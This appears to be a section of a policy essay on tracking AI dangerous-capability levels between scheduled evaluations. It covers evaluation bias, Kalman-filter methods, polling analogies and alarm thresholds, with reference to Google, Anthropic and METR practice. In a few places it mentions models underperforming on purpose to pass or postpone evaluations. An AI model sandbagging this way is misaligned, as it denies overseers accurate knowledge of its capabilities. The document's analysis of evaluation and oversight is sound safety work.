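A scheduled evaluation can miss a dangerous ability that the model has, but any ability it finds is real. Its readings may therefore be biased, although the running example treats them as unbiased. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

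They place all dangers on a single scale and order the tests along it. Tests for anything above the true level, yₜ, always fail. Tests for dangers below it succeed only some of the time, at a rate that the researchers call the test sensitivity, r. The estimate, ŷ, is the highest danger that any test detects. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some value y is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

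where the integral runs from y to yₜ. This is the probability that every test between y and the true level fails to detect anything.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability becomes exp(−k (yₜ − y)). The estimate is then 1/k below the true level on average, once that level is well above the bottom of the scale. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but it is negative by their own formula, which subtracts the true level from the expected estimate.

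In their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5, and the true level rises by 1 per time step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. They also tried reducing both sensitivities to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests.

| | Sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, same sensitivity throughout | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
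| Chance of never detecting the crossing | Almost zero | Just under 10% |
| Average delay, few tests above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |
| Chance of never detecting the crossing | About 10% | 40% |

The average delay counts only crossings that the tests eventually detect, so it falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps for the less sensitive tests even though the tests have become much worse.

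Suppose the sensitivity in the running example is 0.25 per index point. The true level is then 4 points above the evaluation result on average, with a variance of 16. An evaluator who knew this would enter a result of 100 as 104 with a variance of 16. Entering it as 100 with a variance of 4 starts the tracker 4 points too low, which equals 3.6 months of drift. Unbiased benchmark readings would gradually correct the error, unless the evaluator had set the benchmark's scale by matching it to the same evaluation.

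The filter can't learn the sensitivity from the results because, with a constant k, each result is the level minus a fixed amount plus noise, which is the equation at the start of this section. Bova and colleagues assume that an unchanged test gives the same result each time, so repeating the tests doesn't help in their model. Only new tests, or tests that the AI has just become able to pass, add information.

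A good record may not last. In a simulation of competition between developers, early spending on tests kept the estimates accurate, but spending then fell and a large bias appeared just past the danger threshold. In the running example, if sensitivity fell from 0.25 to 0.1, the average shortfall would grow from 4 points to 10.

These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and concluded that sensitivities were hard to infer from them. They also assume that tests never give false alarms, but training a model on similar tasks could cause them. Still, the direction of the bias is plausible for most dangerous-capability tests, and an evaluator should not treat a reassuring result as an unbiased measurement.

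### Losing the evaluation as a reference

Saturation can remove the reference altogether. Anthropic used to test for automated AI research with a set of research tasks that it could run automatically. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of these tasks, and the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1. Its most important evidence instead came from staff, who used the model extensively before release and found that it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic had already said in its August report that it was less confident in its assessment, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

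Anthropic also relied on the AECI and on internal measures of research acceleration. But an evaluator would probably use the AECI as a reading between evaluations too, and a scheduled evaluation that relies on the same index can't correct the index's bias.

Staff judgement has its own biases. Anthropic based its assessment of Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability on offer was "<50%", so even if everyone chose it, the risk could still have been 40%. The form described the survey as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that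 we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied a higher risk.

METR had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. But all these features could bias answers in the same direction, and a larger sample would not remove that error. METR also doubted that staff could judge how much capability better tools might elicit from a model they had hardly used.

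METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a key field of research. Public use is a fairly independent check, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. Better tests are not easy to find either, and Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

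### What happened in election polling

Election results show pollsters how far off their estimates were, a check that AI evaluators lack. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most of the stated margins of error implied.

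| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error (points) | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Error expected from random sampling (points) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Results inside the 95% intervals | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Average size of the shared bias (points) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues checked whether extra noise could explain the errors by simulating polls with twice the sampling variance and no bias. The averages of the simulated polls were still closer to the election results than the averages of the real polls, particularly for Senate and governor's races. The real polls for a given race were therefore missing in the same direction. The researchers suggest this happens because pollsters struggle to reach the same groups and use similar rules to predict who will vote.

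If 25 polls each have a sampling error of 2 points, their average has a stated standard error of 0.4 points, but the shared bias in a typical Senate race is five times as large. Pollsters couldn't subtract this bias in advance, because the errors favoured neither party across all the elections. Biases in different races in the same state were also correlated, at between 0.39 and 0.50. A developer that tests for several dangers with the same tools should expect similarly correlated biases, with all its trackers too low at once.

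*Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2022) uses almost the same equations as a capability tracker. In its model, voters' preferences follow a random walk, each poll adds a bias and noise, and the election result is an exact reading of the final level. Older methods compared polls with the result directly or assumed that preferences moved in a straight line. Tierney and Volfovsky allowed for irregular movement and found that earlier estimates of the bias were too extreme by 10% for presidential elections and 25% for Senate elections. Their own estimates changed little whether they used the last 10 days of polls or the last 100. An evaluator who compares a benchmark score with an evaluation two months later should likewise allow for a change in capability over those months before calling the difference a bias.

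A constant bias does less harm when measuring change. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that it cancels out when people follow a candidate's rise or fall. This helps with Anthropic's threshold, which concerns the pace of progress. If the pace doubled, even tests that capture only 80% of each gain would show the doubling, because both slopes would be 20% too low. The danger is that the tests get worse as progress speeds up. If they captured all of the old gains but only 80% of the new ones, a doubled pace would look like a 60% increase.

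AI evaluations have no election result to be checked against, but developers could retest each model a year after its release with the best tools then available and record how much the first evaluation had missed. The later test still gives only a lower limit on the model's capability, so the true bias may be larger. But several such comparisons would give an evaluator a reasonable first estimate of the size of the bias. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues similarly recommend that pollsters use historical averages.

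### Adding the bias to the filter

Once the evaluator has a prior variance for the bias, the filter can track the bias as an extra state, just as it can track an error shared by some of the readings. Without an unbiased reading, however, the result depends heavily on that prior variance, and no amount of biased data would show which value is right. In the fixed-level example, the remaining variance of the level is 0.8 if the bias has a prior variance of 1, 2 if it is 4, and 3.2 if it is 16.

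The Schmidt–Kalman filter, developed by the engineer Stanley Schmidt, is a more modest alternative. It doesn't try to estimate the bias, but it includes the bias's variance in its calculations and keeps track of how the bias affects the error in the level. In month three of the running example, with a bias variance of 4, the gain is

7 / (7 + 4 + 9) = 0.35

instead of 0.44. The estimate is 103.9 and its variance is 4.6, compared with 104.0 and 3.9 before.

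Raising R from 9 to 13 would give the same answer for this first reading but not for later ones, because the filter would treat the bias as a new error each time. It would eventually report a variance of 4.9 when the true variance was 8.0. The Schmidt–Kalman filter avoids this by carrying forward the covariance between the bias and the error in the level.

The next table compares the methods after four quarterly readings. In the last two columns, the scheduled evaluation has the same bias as the readings, and the evaluator includes this in the two methods that allow for a bias.

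| Method | Reported variance, unbiased evaluation | True variance | Reported variance, biased evaluation | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the bias | 3.9 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Schmidt–Kalman filter | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Bias as an extra state | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

When the evaluation is unbiased, the extra state helps a little, because the first readings after the evaluation contain some information about the bias. When the evaluation is biased too, all three methods are equally inaccurate, and the only advantage of the last two is that their larger variance reflects this. The larger variance still matters for decisions, because for an estimate of 104.0, a variance of 7.9 gives a 1.6% chance that the level is above 110, compared with about 0.1% for a variance of 3.9.

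An evaluator should not centre the bias on zero if the tests err mainly by missing abilities. An evaluator who expects the readings to be 2 points too low should add 2 points to each and use the bias variance to represent the remaining uncertainty.

### Varying the tools and the testers

Using different teams with different tools can turn part of a shared bias into ordinary noise. Suppose four teams test the same model, and each team's bias has a variance of 4. If the biases are unrelated, their average has a variance of 1, and the limit in the fixed-level example falls from 2 to 0.8. If half of each team's bias variance is common to all four, the limit falls only to 1.5. Disagreement between the teams shows how large the separate part is, but not how large the common part is.

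Averaging the teams' scores is also wrong if weak elicitation is the main problem, because every team can miss abilities the model has, so the average tends to be too low. The best team's score is then closer to the truth, but it is partly luck because it is the highest of several noisy scores. The evaluator can remove most of the luck by running that team's method again and using only the new score.

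Outside tests help to the extent that their errors differ from the developer's. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. If Anthropic's tools had lowered all 212 scores, METR's own tests would have been the main chance to notice.

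METR had much deeper access in its later investigation of research at Anthropic, but was still left with uncertainty. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the estimate that progress had roughly doubled had an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which extends well to either side of Anthropic's twofold threshold.

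Even a noisy outside test can be worth having. In the fixed-level example, one unbiased test with a variance of 9, no more precise than a single benchmark score, would lower the remaining variance from 2 to 1.6, which no number of further readings with the shared bias could do.

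## Deciding when to evaluate early

The main decision a tracker can inform is when to hold the next scheduled evaluation. In the running example, it is month three, the estimate is 104.0 with a variance of 3.9, and the next evaluation is due in month six. The evaluator has to decide whether the estimate is close enough to the danger threshold of 110 to justify testing sooner.

### Google's alert thresholds

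When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its safety framework in May 2024, it planned to test models often enough to have notice before one reached a critical capability level. The current version provides this notice with alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If fast progress makes the safety buffer look too small, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the critical level still looks distant, the plan may be only to update the alert threshold.

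According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cybersecurity alert threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro also reached it, but neither reached the critical level. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro more than it otherwise would have because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable but also stayed below the critical level, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*.

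An alert that stays on for model after model still justifies extra testing, but it no longer shows how much closer models have come to the critical level. The scores behind the alert also gave little information about this progress. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's test, which is close to saturation, and none of 13 in the second, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 21%. A probability of crossing the critical level would be more useful, because it can keep rising after the alert goes on.

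### The chance of being above the threshold

To calculate this probability, the evaluator carries the estimate forward to the date of the next evaluation, T months away. With L for the danger threshold, the chance that the level is above it on that date is

p = Φ((m + d T − L) / √(P + Q T))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. In the example, the predicted level in month six is 104.04 + 3.3 = 107.34, with a variance of 3.94 + 3 = 6.94. The threshold is 2.66 points higher, or 1.01 standard deviations, so the chance is about 16%.

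The next table shows how this chance grows with time and how it changes if the variance in month three is really 8 or the estimate is 2 points too low. Errors this large are plausible if every reading shares a bias.

| Month | Tracker correct | Starting variance of 8 | Estimate 2 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (now) | 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| 6 | 16% | 21% | 40% |
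| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% |
| 9 | 58% | 57% | 80% |

A wrong variance matters most while the chance that the capability has passed the threshold is small. By month six it adds only 5 percentage points to that chance, while a 2-point bias adds 24. Once the predicted level has passed the threshold, a larger variance slightly lowers the chance. A wrong drift can be worse than either error. If the pace has doubled to 2.2 points a month, the chance in month six is about 60%.

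The same formula gives the size of the safety buffer. If the evaluator accepts a 10% chance of being above the threshold at the next evaluation, the buffer has to be

d T + 1.28 √(P + Q T)

The first term covers expected progress and the second covers uncertainty. For an evaluation with a variance of 4, the buffer is 10.7 points if the next evaluation is six months away and 6.7 points if it is three months away. The alert threshold for a six-month interval is therefore 99.3, and the result of 100 at the start of the example was already above it. If the drift doubled, the evaluator could use either of the two options in Google's framework, lowering the alert threshold to 92.7 or keeping it at 99.3 and testing every 3.3 months.

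### Crossing during the interval

The formula gives the chance that the level is above 110 on the day of the evaluation. The chance that it has been above 110 at some point by then is higher, because a random walk can cross the threshold and fall back. It would be exactly twice as high if the level had no drift and started from a known point below the threshold. After reaching 110, the level would be equally likely to end the period above or below it, so for every path that ended above, there would be another that had crossed and fallen back.

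An upward drift makes the capability less likely to fall back below the threshold after crossing it. In the example, the chance of crossing at some time between months three and six is about 19%, compared with 16% for being above the threshold at month six.

The higher figure is right if even a short time above the threshold is enough for harm, for instance because someone could steal the model or use it in an attack. But it probably overstates the risk for a company's best model, whose level rarely falls. If the level never fell, the two chances would be equal.

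### Setting an alarm level

How high the chance should be before the evaluator tests early depends on two costs. A needless evaluation takes staff time and may delay other work. A missed crossing leaves a dangerous model without the precautions it needs until the next scheduled test. If p is the chance of a crossing, waiting has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed crossing, and testing has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a needless evaluation. The two are equal when p is

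cost of a needless evaluation / (cost of a needless evaluation + cost of a missed crossing)

This is the alarm level. It assumes that an evaluation always detects a crossing. The last column of the table shows when the chance of being above 110 reaches the alarm level in the running example.

| Missed crossing costs | Alarm level | Month when the chance reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a needless evaluation | 50% | 8.4 |
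| 4 times as much | 20% | 6.3 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 5.5 |
| 19 times as much | 5% | 4.8 |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 3.8 |

The alarm determines when to test, which is not always immediately. The 16% chance is for month six, and a test today would almost certainly find the level still below 110. With an alarm level of 10%, the evaluator should move the evaluation only two weeks earlier, from month six to the middle of month five. With an alarm level of 1%, the evaluation should take place within a month.

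The evaluation has to start before the alarm date because testing takes time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body on its members' practices, puts the time needed to test a model near a threshold at a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings need investigation. If a much better model is due before the alarm date, the evaluator should test it before staff start using it, because the increase in capability will come all at once.

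A missed crossing costs less on average than a catastrophe, because most crossings would not cause one within a few months. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and a missed crossing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one before the next scheduled test. The expected cost of a missed crossing is then $10 million. If a needless evaluation costs $1 million, the alarm level is 1/11, or about 9%.

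Someone who puts the harm a hundred times higher would get an alarm level of 0.1%. The tracker can't reliably estimate probabilities that small, because they depend on the far tail of the bell curve. In that case it makes more sense to apply the precautions without waiting for a test. Similarly, when Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model as having reached that level and applies the corresponding mitigations.

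### What an early evaluation is worth

Real evaluations miss some crossings, and the more an evaluation misses, the less it is worth bringing forward. If an evaluation detects a share s of crossings, the evaluator has to divide the alarm level by s. The next table shows the results for an alarm level that would be 10% with a perfect test, assuming that the evaluation takes place in month six and that the evaluator acts only on a result above 110.

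| Evaluation | Crossings detected | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 10% |
| Variance of 4, no bias | 72% | 14% |
| Variance of 9, no bias | 66% | 15% |
| Variance of 4, reads 2 points low | 38% | 26% |
| Variance of 4, reads 4 points low | 13% | 78% |

More than doubling the variance of the test's noise hardly changes the detection rate, because noise pushes some results up and others down. But it increases false findings from 10% of evaluations to 15%. A downward bias lowers the detection rate much more. Most crossings are by only a point or two, so a test that reads 4 points low misses nearly all of them. An evaluator who knows about the bias can correct for it by acting on results above 106 instead of 110.

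When Bova and colleagues raised the danger threshold in a simulation to a capability range that few tests covered, the chance of never detecting the crossing rose above 80%. Running the same tests a month earlier would achieve little in that case, and the money would be better spent on harder tests.

An early evaluation that is biased low can also make people less careful, because it lowers the tracker's estimate. Suppose the evaluator tests today with a variance of 4 and the result is 104, which matches the tracker's prediction. The calculated chance of being above 110 in month six falls from 16% to 12%, because the estimate has become more certain. If the test instead gives a result 4 points too low, at 100, the calculated chance falls to about 2%, although the model is just as capable.

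### The case for simpler rules

An evaluator could instead test at fixed short intervals. This requires no estimate of drift or noise, and nobody can avoid a test by disputing a reading. In the running example, testing after three months instead of six would have cut the capability's chance of being above the threshold at the next evaluation from 14% to 0.6%, a larger reduction than any realistic set of readings would give.

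But a fixed interval ignores how far the level is from the threshold. If the evaluation had put the level at 90, the chance of being above 110 six months later would have been about 1 in 90,000, and the extra test would have been wasted. Frequent tests are also often worse, as Anthropic found when it tried to evaluate every three months.

The formula above can adjust the interval without any readings. Starting from the evaluation result of 100, the chance reaches 10% after 5.5 months. With the score of 105 in month three, it reaches 10% at almost the same time, because the score raised the estimate but also made it more certain. More surprising scores would have moved the date further, to month 3.9 for a score of 110 and month 7.1 for a score of 100. In a year without surprising readings, a filter may change the testing dates very little.

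Another simple rule is to test whenever training compute has grown by a set factor. A draft of the EU code suggested milestones at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), according to Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, these milestones would be 3.6 to 7.2 months apart.

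A compute trigger is the best way to make sure that someone plans an evaluation for a large new model, because the developer knows the compute before training starts, when no score exists yet, and poor elicitation can't hide it. The trigger works less well after the initial training, because better tools, further training and longer reasoning can all raise capability with little extra training compute. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers let models below a compute threshold skip the full assessment, except for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

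A trigger on any notable rise in scores catches jumps better, since it doesn't depend on a filter that may have mistaken a jump for noise. Suppose the rule calls for testing when a score in month three is at least 5 points above the last evaluation's result. It would catch a one-time jump of 5.8 points, like the one at Mythos Preview, 85% of the time, but ordinary progress would set it off 34% of the time. Requiring 8 points reduces these figures to 61% and 12%. The rule is best suited to triggering a quick follow-up, such as a second test with different tools, because a false alarm then takes up only a few days. The Frontier Model Forum says unexpectedly low scores can also justify closer testing, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

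Experts can use evidence that the filter has no equation for, such as a new training method or a strange transcript. For the threshold on automated research, Google may use information about how much AI has sped up its own work, because it thinks any outsider is unlikely to put much more effort into this capability than Google does, which isn't true of misuse. Experts can also settle whether an alarm was justified. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but experts concluded after further analysis that it had not.

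A company can also use this freedom to explain an alarm away. Bova and colleagues describe how evaluators under a tight deadline may dismiss a first warning as a false positive and then run new tests mainly to justify the dismissal. Those results enter the record and lower the estimated danger. An outsider who sees only the conclusion can't distinguish this from careful retesting.

Deciding which models count as new also takes judgement. When Google announced a much stronger version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, it published no safety results at first. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google held that the increase in capability did not technically trigger its framework's requirements, but that it had run additional safety tests and would share them.

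These rules work well together. A maximum interval limits how long any error can go unnoticed, triggers based on compute and releases cover models that have no scores yet, and experts can call for a test at any time. Evaluators can then use the filter to choose a date within those limits. This is most useful when the capability level is within about a year's drift of the threshold.

### Letting readings advance a test but never delay it

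A high reading can bring an evaluation forward, but it is safer not to let a low reading postpone one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a similar rule for developers' safety frameworks. Signatories reassess the framework every 12 months, or when they have reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate, "whichever is sooner".

The one-way rule protects mainly against readings that are too low. Suppose the score in month three had been 101 instead of 105 only because the testers used poor tools. The estimate would be 102.3, and the calculated chance of being above 110 would not reach 10% until month 6.8. A two-way rule would postpone the evaluation until then, when the real chance would be about 26%, while the one-way rule would keep it in month six, when the real chance would be 16%. The one-way rule also removes the incentive to choose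 benchmarks that are easy to fail, and it prevents a model from delaying its own evaluation by underperforming on purpose.

The first drawback is extra evaluations. Some readings will be too high by chance, and under a one-way rule nothing offsets them. Suppose a developer tracks ten dangerous capabilities and each tracker has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one that quarter is 40%. Teams that keep responding to false alarms may have less time for scheduled evaluations or may stop taking alarms seriously.

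A less obvious drawback is that the developer has a reason to collect fewer readings, since they can only add to its work. The rule therefore needs to require a minimum set of readings and treat a missing one as grounds for a test.

The evaluator also has to decide whether a later reading can cancel an alarm. If any low score could cancel it, a developer could keep testing until it got one, but if no later reading could, a software fault would force a full evaluation. A reasonable compromise is to cancel an alarm only when someone has found and documented what was wrong with the reading that caused it. Only a full evaluation should restart the six-month clock, because otherwise quick automated tests could postpone the next full evaluation indefinitely.

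I would not make the schedule permanent, though. If the level is far below the threshold in several full evaluations in a row, the developer can reasonably lengthen the interval between later ones. That decision is based on thorough tests, and outsiders can examine it before it takes effect.

### What the tracker's owner should publish

Outsiders can judge a tracker only if they can repeat its calculations and see what the owner did with the results. The European Commission already asks signatories to describe and justify their trigger points in their frameworks. They also have to give the assumptions and uncertainties behind their estimates of when a model will reach a higher risk tier. For a tracker, the owner should publish:

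- what the latent level measures, and why the danger threshold is where it is
- the equations, the drift, Q, R, and the assumed size of any shared bias
- every reading with its date, the forecast made beforehand and the forecast error, including readings the owner rejected
- the chance of being above the threshold at the next evaluation, with and without an allowance for bias
- the alarm level and the two costs behind it
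- every alarm, what the owner did about it, and who could overrule it

Score forecasts are the most useful way to check the tracker, because they can be checked against results several times a year. A 16% chance of crossing a threshold is nearly impossible to check, because each threshold is crossed for the first time only once.

The owner should also keep a dated record of changes, as the EU code requires for safety frameworks, and show how each change affects old results. For example, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for weapons, and Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not, but Google had revised its framework in between to better reflect real-world harm. Applying the old and new thresholds to both models would show how much of the difference came from the revision.

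Some details would help attackers, such as which steps of a cyberattack a model still fails at. The owner can withhold these from the public and give them to a regulator or an outside evaluator. The alarm level and the forecasts rarely need to be secret, and the owner should publish them before the readings arrive.
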